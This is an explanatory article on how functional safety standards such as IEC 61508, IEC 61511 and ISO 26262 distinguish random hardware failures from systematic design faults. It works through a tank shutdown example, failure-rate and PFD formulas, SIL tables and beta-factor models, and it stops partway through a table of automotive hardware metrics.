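# Random Hardware Failures and Systematic Design Faults in Safety Standards

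## Faults, failures and safety functions

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with equipment that automatically detects a dangerous condition and acts on it, such as the system that shuts down a reactor or the controller that fires a car's airbag. Its standards sort failures into two kinds. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, and the standards set numerical limits on them. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design, manufacture, procedures or documentation, and they include every software failure. For these, the standards prescribe how carefully people must specify, build and check the system, rather than setting a separate failure rate.

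In the 1970s, designers of safety systems attended mainly to random hardware failures, according to an overview by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022). Protective logic then ran on electromechanical relays, which engineers found fairly easy to understand and check. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many specialists doubted that they belonged in safety systems. One reason, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), was that a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. The IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508, its general standard for such systems, in 1998.

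### A tank, a sensor and a valve

A small example can introduce most of the vocabulary. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes a tank with a pressure sensor (called a "transmitter" in the industry), a controller and a shutdown valve. The controller compares each pressure reading with a fixed limit. If the reading is above the limit, the controller cuts the signal to a small electrically operated valve, which makes the large shutdown valve close.

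Closing that valve at high pressure is a safety function, an action the system must perform to reach or keep a safe state. The IEC overview splits a safety function into what has to happen and how likely it is to happen when needed. For the tank, the first part might be "close the inlet valve within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar". The second part involves failure probabilities. Both parts apply to the whole chain from sensor to valve, since even a perfect controller cannot close a seized valve.

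Engineers try to design equipment so that foreseeable failures leave it in a safe state. For example, a spring can close a shutdown valve when power is lost, so a cut cable stops production but hurts nobody. This is a safe failure. If the valve sticks open, that is a dangerous failure, because it disables the safety function. Whether a failure is safe or dangerous depends on what the valve is for. On a cooling line that has to open in an emergency, sticking open would be the safe failure.

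### From fault to failure

The usual account of how such a system goes wrong comes from computer science. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event in which the system stops delivering correct service.

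Suppose a resistor in the pressure transmitter cracks, and the circuit now produces a reading of 1.8 bar whatever the true pressure. The crack is the fault and the frozen value is the error. Once the wrong value leaves the transmitter, the transmitter has failed, and the controller, which itself works correctly, has a fault at its input. At every level, the failure of a part becomes a fault in the larger system. The safety function fails only when the pressure climbs past 2.6 bar and the valve stays open.

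Now suppose the resistor is sound and the fault is in the controller's program. The programmer has stored the change in pressure between two readings in a variable too small to hold a large jump. The valve closes correctly when pressure rises slowly, but a sudden surge overflows the variable and leaves a small number in memory, so the valve stays open. The fault was in every copy of the program from the first day. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant until some input, the "activation pattern", makes it produce an error. Even then, the system might not fail, because the program could overwrite the bad value before using it.

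A system can also fail while meeting its specification. If the tank bursts at 3 bar but the specification sets the limit at 3.6 bar, the controller will let the pressure rise until the tank bursts. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they judge a system by its intended function, and they place the fault in the specification.

The standards use these words in a different order. In the IEC's vocabulary, which Lundteigen (2026) follows in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a failure is the loss of an ability and a fault is the resulting state of being unable to perform, so the fault comes after the failure. The two usages agree well enough for the resistor, which fails, remains faulty and so causes trouble one level up. In both usages, a fault is a defect or abnormal condition that can lead to a failure. The overflow fits the IEC's wording less well, because nothing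 in the controller lost an ability it once had.

### Rare demands and continuous operation

The tank's shutdown function is idle on most days. An event that requires it to respond is called a demand, and the standards class safety functions by how often demands occur. In low-demand mode they occur once a year or less, as with airbags and most plant shutdown systems. In high-demand mode they occur more often, as with emergency stops on machines. In continuous mode the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, and railway signalling is the usual example. Lundteigen says that people sometimes dispute the boundary of one demand a year and that it may have been a pragmatic choice.

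The mode does not depend on whether the electronics are switched on. The certification company Intertek (2026) gives the example of a household smoke alarm, which senses the air all day but may never be exposed to a fire.

The mode changes how a failure does harm. If the tank's valve seizes in March, nobody may notice until a test in December, and the seizure matters only if the pressure surges in between. The natural measure is therefore the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function does not work when a demand comes. A signalling system that wrongly shows green endangers the next train, so its safety depends on how often such failures begin. The measure for continuous and high-demand modes is therefore the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. It is usually abbreviated PFH, for "probability of dangerous failure per hour", although it is a frequency.

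### Failure rates and the exponential law

Both measures are based on the failure rate, written λ (lambda), which is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. Failure rates for electronic parts are so small that engineers often give them in FIT, or failures per billion hours. One failure per million hours is 1,000 FIT.

The simplest assumption is that λ stays constant. In each short interval dt, a fraction λ·dt of the devices still working then fails, so the surviving share R obeys dR/dt = −λR. The solution is the exponential law:

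R(t) = exp(−λt)

Here R(t) is the probability that a device has survived to time t. The mean time to failure (MTTF) is 1/λ.

A pressure transmitter might have dangerous, hidden failures at a rate of one per million hours, a value that Lundteigen uses for illustration. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance that the transmitter goes a year without such a failure is exp(−0.00876), or about 99.1%. Out of a thousand such transmitters, roughly nine will fail this way within a year.

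The law has a property called memorylessness. If a device has already lasted s hours, its chance of lasting another t is exp(−λ(s + t)) / exp(−λs) = exp(−λt), which does not depend on its age s. A five-year-old transmitter therefore has the same 99.1% chance of surviving the next year as a new one. According to the engineering statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, the exponential is the only distribution with a constant failure rate, so anyone who quotes a single unchanging λ for a device also assumes memorylessness. Lundteigen points out that this property would be absurd for people, since it would make the risk of dying independent of age.

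A hardware device's failure rate tends to follow a "bathtub curve" over its life, high at first while manufacturing defects show up, then low and roughly flat, then rising as parts wear out. The exponential law assumes a constant failure rate, so it describes the flat stretch. Minitab's *Uses of the exponential distribution to model reliability data* recommends the law for parts such as resistors and transistors, and warns against it for parts such as ball bearings, which corrode or wear before the product's expected life ends. A shutdown valve can belong in either group, depending on whether the plant replaces it before it wears out.

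The transmitter's mean time to failure of a million hours, or 114 years, describes how rarely transmitters in a large group fail during their useful life. No one expects a single transmitter to last that long.

Calculating the probability of failure on demand from a failure rate λ also requires the time τ between tests that would reveal a hidden failure. The probability that the device has failed is zero just after a test, rises almost linearly to λτ, and returns to zero at the next test. Its average over the interval is λτ/2, provided that λτ is small and each test finds every failure. Testing twice as often therefore halves the average probability. Yearly tests and Lundteigen's illustrative rates for the three devices give the following results for the tank.

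| Device | Dangerous hidden failures per hour | FIT | Mean time to such a failure | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 114 years | 0.0044 |
| Controller | 0.0000001 | 100 | 1,142 years | 0.0004 |
| Shutdown valve | 0.000003 | 3,000 | 38 years | 0.0131 |
| Whole function | 0.0000041 | 4,100 | 28 years | 0.018 |

All three devices must work, so their failure rates add up, and their probabilities of failure very nearly do too. The function would fail on about one demand in 56, mostly because of the valve. If the pressure surges dangerously once in ten years, an unprotected surge would occur about once in 560 years. In continuous service, where every dangerous failure creates a hazard at once, the same failure rates would lead to a hazard about once in 28 years. The difference comes entirely from the tests and the rarity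 of surges.

### Redundancy and shared faults

To guard against a shutdown valve failing to close, engineers can install a second one in line on the same pipe, so that the flow stops if either valve closes. They call this a one-out-of-two arrangement. They often install sensors in threes, and the controller starts a shutdown when any two indicate a hazard, so a single faulty sensor can neither block a shutdown nor cause a needless one.

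If the two valves fail independently, the gain is large. The chance that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², and its average over the test interval is (λτ)²/3. For the tank's valves this is 0.00023, against 0.0131 for a single valve, a 57-fold improvement. (Simply squaring 0.0131 would give a slightly lower and wrong answer, because both valves are most likely to have failed at the same time, late in the interval.)

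The benefit of a second valve depends on the two valves failing independently. Lundteigen gives the example of two valves with the same undersized actuator, the device that drives a valve shut. If the pressure is too strong for that actuator, neither valve closes, and a third of the same model would not help. This is a common cause failure, in which one cause disables several channels. If one valve failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both valves together, the pair's probability of failure on demand rises from 0.00023 to 0.0015, and common cause failures account for seven-eighths of the higher figure.

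Two controllers running the same code both contain the overflow fault, so the same surge makes both compute the same wrong number and leave the valve open. According to Avižienis and colleagues, identical channels suit physical faults, on the assumption that hardware components fail independently, but design faults that the same input reliably triggers call for channels with separate designs. Identical channels can still help against design faults that are hard to trigger twice, since a system that goes back and repeats the computation may get the right answer.

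### The standards

Five standards matter most for what follows:

- IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry, and manufacturers of components are its main users.
- IEC 61511 adapts it for chemical plants, refineries and the rest of the process industry, where plant owners and engineering firms assemble safety systems from such components.
- ISO 26262 adapts it for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles.
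- DO-178C covers software in aircraft.
- DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware in aircraft.

IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, each of which sets a range for either the probability of failure on demand or the hourly frequency of failure. Lundteigen acknowledges that these two measures leave out some types of failure, and gives this as one reason the levels also include requirements for software, procedures and tools.

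The IEC overview cites a study by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%. These incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, but they suggest that nearly two thirds were caused by systematic faults present before the equipment entered service.

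An engineer who calculates the tank's probability of failure on demand includes the cracked resistor, as part of the transmitter's failure rate, but not the overflow in the controller's program. Yet either one leaves the valve open with the pressure above 2.6 bar and rising, and an operator standing by the tank could not tell which was the cause.

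## How standards define random and systematic failure

IEC 61508 defines random hardware failure and systematic failure in Part 4, its volume of definitions. Ladkin (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, quotes both definitions, with their notes, from the 2010 edition. A random hardware failure is one "occurring at a random time" that results from "possible degradation mechanisms in the hardware". A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or "other relevant factors" can eliminate that cause.

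According to the notes, a device's many components degrade by different mechanisms and at different speeds, and manufacturing tolerances make the failure times vary further. Such devices therefore fail "at predictable rates but at unpredictable (i.e. random) times". Nobody can accurately calculate the rate of systematic failures, according to another note, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Repair alone usually leaves the cause of a systematic failure in place, and an engineer can bring on the failure by simulating that cause. If a technician swaps the tank's controller for a new one of the same model, the replacement will have the same overflow fault, and a simulated pressure surge will trigger it on the workbench.

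Under a note to the standard's definition of failure, failures are "either random (in hardware) or systematic (in hardware or software)", so every software failure is systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that software failures can still be treated statistically, since the inputs that trigger a bug may themselves arrive at random. Ladkin writes that "random" in the standard means "that your kit breaks", which is narrower than its meaning in statistics.

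Both clauses were already in a draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997). The draft defined failure only as the loss of an ability, but the 2010 edition added operation "in any way other than as required", which includes the overflow. A third edition is close to completion. DPS's *IEC 61508-4 ED3*, a catalogue entry from Albania's standards body, gives June 2026 as the registration date for the final text of Part 4.

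### Where the division came from

Redmill writes in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that before software and microprocessors spread through safety systems, engineers normally assumed that a reliable system was a safe one. They combined the components' failure rates, often using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures lead to a system failure. This method leaves out mistakes in specification and design. A program has no parts that wear out, so the method would give it a failure rate of zero.

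Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) issued a booklet on microprocessors in 1981 and full guidelines on programmable electronics in 1987. Brazendale and Lloyd's *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems* explains that the guidelines classified software failure as systematic, meaning design-related. The remedy was closer scrutiny of the design process, and the HSE supplied sixteen checklists with over 100 questions relevant to software. According to Brazendale's *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* (1995), feedback on the guidelines showed demand for a general standard, which led to the draft that became IEC 61508.

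Brazendale and Lloyd describe an accident at a chemical reactor that shows why the HSE concentrated on design. The programmers had been told to make the computer leave all controls as they were whenever an alarm occurred. One day, just after reactant had been added to the batch, the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls while the flow of cooling water was still low. While the operators investigated the gearbox, the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. No component of the computer had broken, and the program ran as written.

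Jones's *Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant* describes about fifty incident reports that the HSE logged over a few months in the late 1980s. About half involved software problems, a third involved confusion between operators and the computer, and a third involved maintenance (the groups overlap). Only a tenth were traceable to faults in computer hardware. The sample is small and includes only reported incidents.

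### Cause, cure and predictability

The definitions and their notes combine three tests:

- **Cause:** did the failure come from physical degradation, or from a mistake in design, manufacture or procedure?
- **Cure:** would a redesign or a new procedure remove the failure for good?
- **Predictability:** is there a stable failure rate that engineers can estimate from past failures?

For the resistor and the overflow, all three tests give the same answer. For other failures they often don't.

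| Failure | Cause | Cure | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capacitor dries out with age | Random | Random: a better capacitor also ages | Random, though the rate rises with age |
| A circuit track too thin for its current burns through | Mixed: a design error speeds up degradation | Systematic: a wider track removes the problem | Random: burnouts are scattered in time |
| Parts from a bad production batch fail early | Mixed: a manufacturing error weakens the parts | Systematic: the maker corrects the process | Mixed: the batch has a rate, but it does not carry over to other batches |
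| A valve sticks after skipped maintenance | Mixed: corrosion does the damage, but people let it | Systematic: the plant enforces its schedule | Mixed: the rate is stable while the plant's habits are |
| Radiation flips a bit in memory | Neither | Mostly random: a redesign reduces the errors | Random |
| A program mishandles 29 February | Systematic | Systematic | Systematic |

The thin track shows the conflict most clearly. Suppose a factory has 2,000 of these boards in service and 20 burn through each year. That is about 1.1 failures per million hours, which is as usable as the rate for the tank's pressure transmitter. But the cause is a design error, and the old rate no longer applies once the factory widens the track.

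A capacitor failure is clearly random only if the designer chose the capacitor well. A capacitor rated for 3 volts in a circuit that needs 5 is a systematic fault, and so is one that wears out before the product's intended life ends. An engineer who finds a failed capacitor on a board can't classify the failure without knowing what the designer should have specified.

Whether the stuck valve counts as a random or a systematic failure also depends on which document the analyst uses. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* compares several schemes. The PDS method, a Norwegian approach to the reliability of safety systems, treats mistakes in operation and maintenance as systematic. ISO/TR 12489, a technical report for the oil and gas industry, has a separate class for random human failures. The *Random Failure* entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, reproduces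 the ISO report's examples, which include errors in routine work due to inattention, stress or tiredness. A technician who forgets to grease one valve would thus cause a random failure under ISO/TR 12489 and a systematic one under the PDS method.

A flipped bit fits neither IEC 61508 definition well. Morgan (2018) argues in *Systematic and random error in systems* that it is physically random but hardly counts as degradation, since the memory cell is undamaged and works again once the program rewrites it. In practice, it is grouped with hardware failures because its rate can be measured.

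Anyone who knows about the leap-day bug can predict the date of the next failure, but the bug has no useful failure rate. Suppose 1,000 controllers contain the bug and run for 1,461 days, from 1 March to the next leap day. All of them work for the first 1,460 days and fail on the last. The average is about 29 failures per million hours, which is too high for the first 1,460 days and far too low for the leap day.

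### Two rival definitions

IEC 61511, the process industry version, defines a systematic failure in its 2016 edition as one "related to a pre-existing fault, which consistently occurs under particular conditions". It keeps the requirement that only a modification can remove the fault. Ed Marszal, who worked on the standard, reads the clause and its notes aloud in a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis. The notes list maintenance among the sources of error and warn of common cause failures, because similar devices are likely to contain the same faults.

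IEC 61511's definition of systematic failure no longer includes the word "deterministic". In *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures*, Thomas, who sits on the committees for both IEC 61511 and IEC 61508, considers this a serious mistake. An undersized actuator will never close its valve against full pressure, so that failure is deterministic. Poor frost protection, or a design temperature set too low, only makes failures more frequent. Thomas argues that a strict reading of IEC 61508 would exclude these failures from the systematic class, whereas IEC 61511 includes them and then advises engineers to leave them out of the calculation.

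That strict reading is open to doubt because the notes in IEC 61508 list human error in hardware design as a cause of systematic failure and make no exception for errors that only raise a failure rate. "Deterministic" may mean only that an investigator can trace the failure to one definite cause, regardless of when it occurs. If so, the low design temperature is systematic under both standards.

The IEC's online vocabulary, Electropedia, defines the term differently. Its entry *systematic failure* (2015) reads "failure that consistently occurs under particular conditions of handling, storage or use", which replaces the cure test with repeatability. A note adds that not all reproducible failures are systematic. For example, an old capacitor might fail every time its cabinet gets hot, although the underlying cause is age. Another Electropedia entry, *systematic failure* (2014), copies the IEC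 61508 definition word for word. Ladkin, who worked for a time on the committee behind the 2015 wording, attributes the mismatch partly to that committee sharing almost no members with the IEC 61508 committee.

### Does every hardware failure have a design cause?

The chip maker Analog Devices' blog post *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* suggests that perhaps every random failure can be traced to somebody's mistake if an investigator looks hard enough, and applies this idea to each part of the bathtub curve. On this view, parts wear out in service because someone chose parts with too short a life, and parts fail early because the manufacturer did not screen out the weak ones. For failures in the flat middle of the curve, the company might find, when it examines failed chips that customers return, that a wider track or denser metal at one spot would have prevented the failure. If an electrical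 surge destroyed the chip, either the documentation was inadequate or the customer used the chip outside its limits.

The post also considers two other definitions. Random failures might be the ones that nobody can reproduce, or the ones that only an "unpalatable" change could prevent, such as switching to a more expensive manufacturing process. The post adopts neither definition. Its practical answer is that IEC 61508 has measures for both kinds of failure, so an engineer who applies all of them needn't decide where the boundary lies.

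That is good enough for a designer, but it doesn't help someone sorting failure reports from a plant. A better reply draws on the note about predictable rates. Every failed chip may have its own microscopic cause, but the failure rate across a million chips can still be steady. Widening the track at one spot would lower that rate slightly, and other spots would still fail. The objection does succeed against the cure test, whose result depends on how much a manufacturer is willing to spend.

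### Failures left out of the count

People who calculate failure rates from field records have a more practical complaint. According to *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, the standards committees left systematic failures out of failure-rate calculations because they assumed that a change of design or procedure would fix each one permanently. In practice, the fix may not work. Analysts also interpret the two classes very differently, and some classify most failures as systematic.

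The effect can be large. Suppose a plant tests 100 shutdown valves once a year for ten years and finds 26 stuck. That gives about three failures per million hours, the rate used for the tank's valve, and an average probability of failure on demand of 0.013. If an analyst blames 20 of the 26 on poor maintenance and excludes them, the calculated probability falls to 0.003, but the valves will keep failing at the old rate unless maintenance improves.

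Thomas reports that failure rates on manufacturers' safety certificates are often a tenth of the rates users record. The certified rates exclude systematic failures, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Lundteigen and Rausand note that manufacturers' figures assume devices are within their useful life, whereas users' records also include worn-out devices.

In the Kenexis podcast, Marszal defends leaving systematic failures unquantified. He sees "very little benefit" in putting numbers on them, because the numbers would not help anyone design a safe system. He would rather rely on verification, validation and audits than on "pencil whipping it with some calculations". Redmill argues that probabilistic methods are not valid for specification and design faults.

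These replies suit the leap-day bug, which is easy to correct and for which a rate would be useless. They are much weaker for stuck valves, which fail at scattered times and in countable numbers. Thomas points out that the standards are also inconsistent, because they require engineers to include common cause failures in the same calculation, and most of those have systematic causes. The exida paper recommends counting every failure and reviewing each one to see whether a repeat is preventable. If a correction works, later records will show fewer failures and the calculated rate will fall. This policy still allows the audits that Marszal wants.

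### Keeping a failure rate valid

*Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure*, published by Schäbe in September 2025, gives a different reason for controlling systematic failures. Engineers usually measure a failure rate in one setting, such as a laboratory, and use it in another, but the rate stays valid only if the relevant conditions are the same. Schäbe, who considers only hardware, describes two kinds of change that can make it invalid. A heavier load changes only the parameters of the probability law, while a single overwhelming influence can make the law itself irrelevant. For example, if high voltage from a railway's power supply reaches equipment that can't withstand it, the equipment fails at once, however reliable it was in the laboratory.

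Mistakes in specification and design allow both kinds of change. Suppose nobody noted that the tank's pressure transmitter would sit beside a furnace. Its rate of one failure per million hours was based on cooler surroundings, so it no longer applies. On this account, the hazard analysis, specification and environmental tests both prevent systematic failures and justify the rate engineers use for random ones.

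The constant failure rate in the exponential law depends on the same kind of work. Manufacturers can remove early failures by running new parts for a while before delivery, which is called "burn-in", and owners can replace parts before they age. Schäbe finds that IEC 61508 requires burn-in for its two highest safety integrity levels and ISO 26262 mentions it for its upper levels, but the railway standards and DO-254 do not mention it. Schäbe also finds no treatment of ageing in DO-254, the railway standards or the system-level part of ISO 26262.

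Schäbe also claims that under some influences a probability "would fail to exist". That seems too strong, because contact with a railway's power supply occurs with some frequency, and Schäbe accepts elsewhere in the paper that the triggers of systematic failures occur at random. The narrower claim that the laboratory rate stops applying is enough for the argument.

The paper states that expert committees assembled the measures against systematic failures from experience, and not mainly to preserve probability models. It also states that nobody has shown the measures are sufficient to preserve those models at any safety integrity level, or calculated how far the remaining systematic failures shift the final probability. Schäbe thinks that calculation is probably impossible.

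## How safety integrity levels set failure-rate targets for hardware

To choose a safety integrity level (SIL), engineers calculate a risk reduction factor, which is the frequency of a hazardous event without the safety function divided by the frequency that the plant's owner or regulator will tolerate. In Lundteigen's example, a tank's pressure would exceed its design limit once in five years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The factor is 2,000, so a shutdown function that provides all the protection may fail on at most one demand in 2,000. This probability of failure on demand, 0.0005, falls in SIL 3.

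| Level | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) | Same rate in FIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
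| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |

A failure probability or frequency exactly on a boundary belongs to the less demanding level, according to the inequalities in Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems*. In *Concepts and Requirements*, Lundteigen and Rausand round a year to 10,000 hours, which gives each level the same numerical limits per demand and per year. A SIL 2 function then fails less than once in 100 demands, or less than once in 100 years of continuous operation. The tank function calculated earlier, at 0.018, reaches only SIL 1.

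Lundteigen considers a failure probability below 0.00001 unrealistic for a single function. Some industries rule out SIL 4, but railway signalling depends on it because little else protects the trains.

A plant can also split the factor of 2,000 between a shutdown function that fails on one demand in 100 and a mechanical relief valve that fails on one in 20, provided that the two fail independently. The shutdown function is then on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen picks the stricter level in such cases. The relief valve gets no SIL because the standards do not cover purely mechanical equipment. The plant's ordinary control system may also help, but under a common method called layer of protection analysis it can be credited with a factor of at most 10, since a higher factor would amount to claiming SIL 1 for equipment that was not built to SIL 1.

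Industries set the tolerable frequency differently. According to Lundteigen, offshore oil and gas operators often accept the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, once in 10,000 years, and typically allow a single type of event to cause that loss a tenth as often.

### One channel

A channel is a device, or chain of devices, that can perform the function by itself. Continual self-testing reveals some of its dangerous failures at once. The rest stay hidden until a periodic inspection, called a proof test, or a real demand. In the following formulas, λ is the rate of these dangerous undetected failures and τ is the time between proof tests.

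The average probability of failure on demand used earlier, λτ/2, comes from averaging the failure probability, which is about λt at time t after a test, over the whole interval:

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

With yearly tests, the pressure transmitter's 0.0044 is in SIL 2. The exact exponential gives a result only 0.3% lower.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, also interpret the average as the fraction of time the device is out of action. For the transmitter, that is 38 hours a year. Few real outages would last about that long, because about one transmitter in 114 fails in a given year and then stays out of action for half a year on average before the test finds the failure.

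The formula holds only if the test finds every hidden failure. If the test misses one in ten, the missed failures accumulate for as long as the transmitter stays in service. Over 20 years, this raises the average probability from 0.0044 to about 0.013, which meets only SIL 1.

The Norwegian PDS method accounts for this problem. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using PDS method* adds to the usual average both the downtime for testing and repair and the probability of a failure that functional tests cannot reveal. Lundteigen (2007) notes that such hidden failures are often systematic. The undersized actuator is an example, since it may close its valve in every test at low pressure.

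### Two channels and the beta factor

Now add a second transmitter, so that either one can start the shutdown. If the two fail independently, the earlier formula for a redundant pair applies:

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ (λt)² dt = (λτ)²/3

This comes to 0.000026, about 170 times lower than for one transmitter and low enough for SIL 4. Multiplying the separate averages, the mistake noted earlier, gives a result that is 25% too low here and 50% too low with three channels. Lundteigen and Rausand give a correction factor for this error in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*.

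Engineers usually allow for common cause failures with the beta factor, β, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause shared with the other channels. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, split λ into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a shared part, βλ, and treat the shared part as one extra component whose failure disables both channels:

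PFD ≈ [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

| Beta factor | Independent failures | Shared failures | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000026 | 0 | 0.000026 | SIL 4 |
| 1% | 0.000025 | 0.000044 | 0.000069 | SIL 4 |
| 5% | 0.000023 | 0.000219 | 0.00024 | SIL 3 |
| 10% | 0.000021 | 0.000438 | 0.00046 | SIL 3 |

At 5%, shared failures account for nine-tenths of the total. A third transmitter would barely help, lowering the total from 0.00024 to 0.00022, because in this model a shared cause disables every channel, however many there are. This assumption is pessimistic for some causes. IEC 61508 offers an alternative, the binomial failure rate model, in which random shocks hit the whole group and may disable only some of its channels.

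Engineers can estimate β from failure records, but records of double failures are scarce, so they often use judgment or a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508 has 37 questions: 20 on physical design, 3 on analysis, 10 on procedures and competence, and 4 on the environment. Each "yes" adds points, and a table converts the total into a β between 0.5% and 5% for controllers, or between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 gives the most weight to operating procedures and has a much wider range, from 0.1% if every factor gets the best grade to 30% if every factor gets the worst.

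Rausand and Lundteigen find several weaknesses in the IEC checklist. Even designers struggle to answer some of the questions, and nobody has explained the scores. Improving the answers to one or two questions may leave β unchanged, so the checklist gives a plant little reason to make small improvements. For the two transmitters, using a β of 10% instead of 1% changes the result nearly sevenfold, and the line between SIL 4 and SIL 3 falls at a β of about 1.7%. Answers to 37 yes-or-no questions seem unlikely to determine β that precisely.

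Thomas's point that most common cause failures are systematic fits the root causes that Rausand and Lundteigen list, such as mistakes in specification, design and maintenance. In a redundant system, systematic causes can therefore account for most of a figure meant to describe random hardware failure.

Repairs can matter even more than common causes. In one example from Lundteigen and Rausand, with the same failure rate and test interval, a repair takes a month, and the crew disconnects both channels while the plant keeps running. This adds 0.0015 to the probability of failure, about six times the total at a β of 5%. If the crew isolates only the failed channel, the repair adds less than a hundredth as much.

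### Limits on the architecture

An engineer could calculate that a single device meets SIL 3 just by assuming a low enough failure rate. IEC 61508 therefore also limits the level that an engineer may claim for a given arrangement of hardware. Lundteigen compares these limits to "brake pads" because they restrain trust in the calculation. The limits depend on three properties.

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of dangerous faults that a group of devices can have and still do its job. It is 0 for a single device and 1 for a pair in which either device is enough, or for a two-out-of-three arrangement.

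The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe or dangerous but detected:

SFF = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU)

The subscripts stand for safe, dangerous detected and dangerous undetected. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the device's self-tests detect, λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU). Suppose the transmitter has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, as before, plus three detected dangerous failures and two safe failures over the same period. Its diagnostic coverage is 3/4, or 75%, and its safe failure fraction is 5/6, or 83%.

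The last property is complexity. A type A device has well-understood ways of failing, predictable behavior when it fails, and enough dependable failure data. A device that lacks any of these is type B. Valves and simple switches are usually type A, while controllers and "smart" sensors, which contain software, are usually type B. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Architectural Constraints* reproduces this version of the limits:

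| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerates 0 faults | Type A, 1 fault | Type A, 2 faults | Type B, tolerates 0 faults | Type B, 1 fault | Type B, 2 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to under 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to under 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

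A single smart transmitter is limited to SIL 1, although its calculated probability of failure on demand, 0.0044, is in the SIL 2 range. A pair is limited to SIL 2, although its calculated probability, 0.00024, is in the SIL 3 range. In each case, the lower SIL applies.

Lundteigen counts a detected failure toward the safe failure fraction only if the crew fixes it quickly compared with the time a hazard takes to develop, or if the device automatically forces a shutdown. Failures that have no effect on the function do not count, which stops manufacturers from raising the fraction by including harmless breakdowns.

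The fraction is still an awkward measure because extra safe failures raise it. If the transmitter had six safe failures per million hours instead of two, its safe failure fraction would rise from 83% to 90%, and a single unit could qualify for SIL 2. The transmitter would be no better at detecting high pressure and would shut the plant down needlessly three times as often.

Lundteigen and Rausand also ask what the table is based on and whether such rules might be a "false comfort", though they conclude that it usefully preserves good practice. The rule for mixed devices shows why one might worry. It takes the highest level that any parallel channel qualifies for and adds the number of faults the group can tolerate. In Lundteigen's example, two SIL 1 channels and one SIL 2 channel together reach SIL 4. Each extra channel raises the level by one, whereas under the beta-factor model the third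 transmitter improved the result by only a tenth. An engineer has to satisfy both the table and the calculation, so the calculation would often rule out a level that the table allows.

An alternative, Route 2H, does not use the safe failure fraction. It allows a single device for SIL 2 in low-demand mode and requires tolerance of one fault for SIL 3 and two for SIL 4. The manufacturer needs extensive field records, and the calculation must allow for uncertainty in the failure rate, for example by using a value that the true rate is 90% likely to be below.

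These rules come from the 2010 edition. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, a catalogue entry for the draft third edition of the hardware volume, lists new requirements on common cause failures and diagnostic functions. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

### The metrics for road vehicles

ISO 26262 has its own scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Engineers assign a level to each hazard based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the relevant driving situation occurs, and how well a typical driver could cope. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is an ASIL D hazard, while a brake light failure is typically ASIL B.

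The standard then sets three numerical targets for the hardware. It sets none for ASIL A, and for ASIL B they are recommendations.

| Metric | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | At least 90% | At least 97% | At least 99% |
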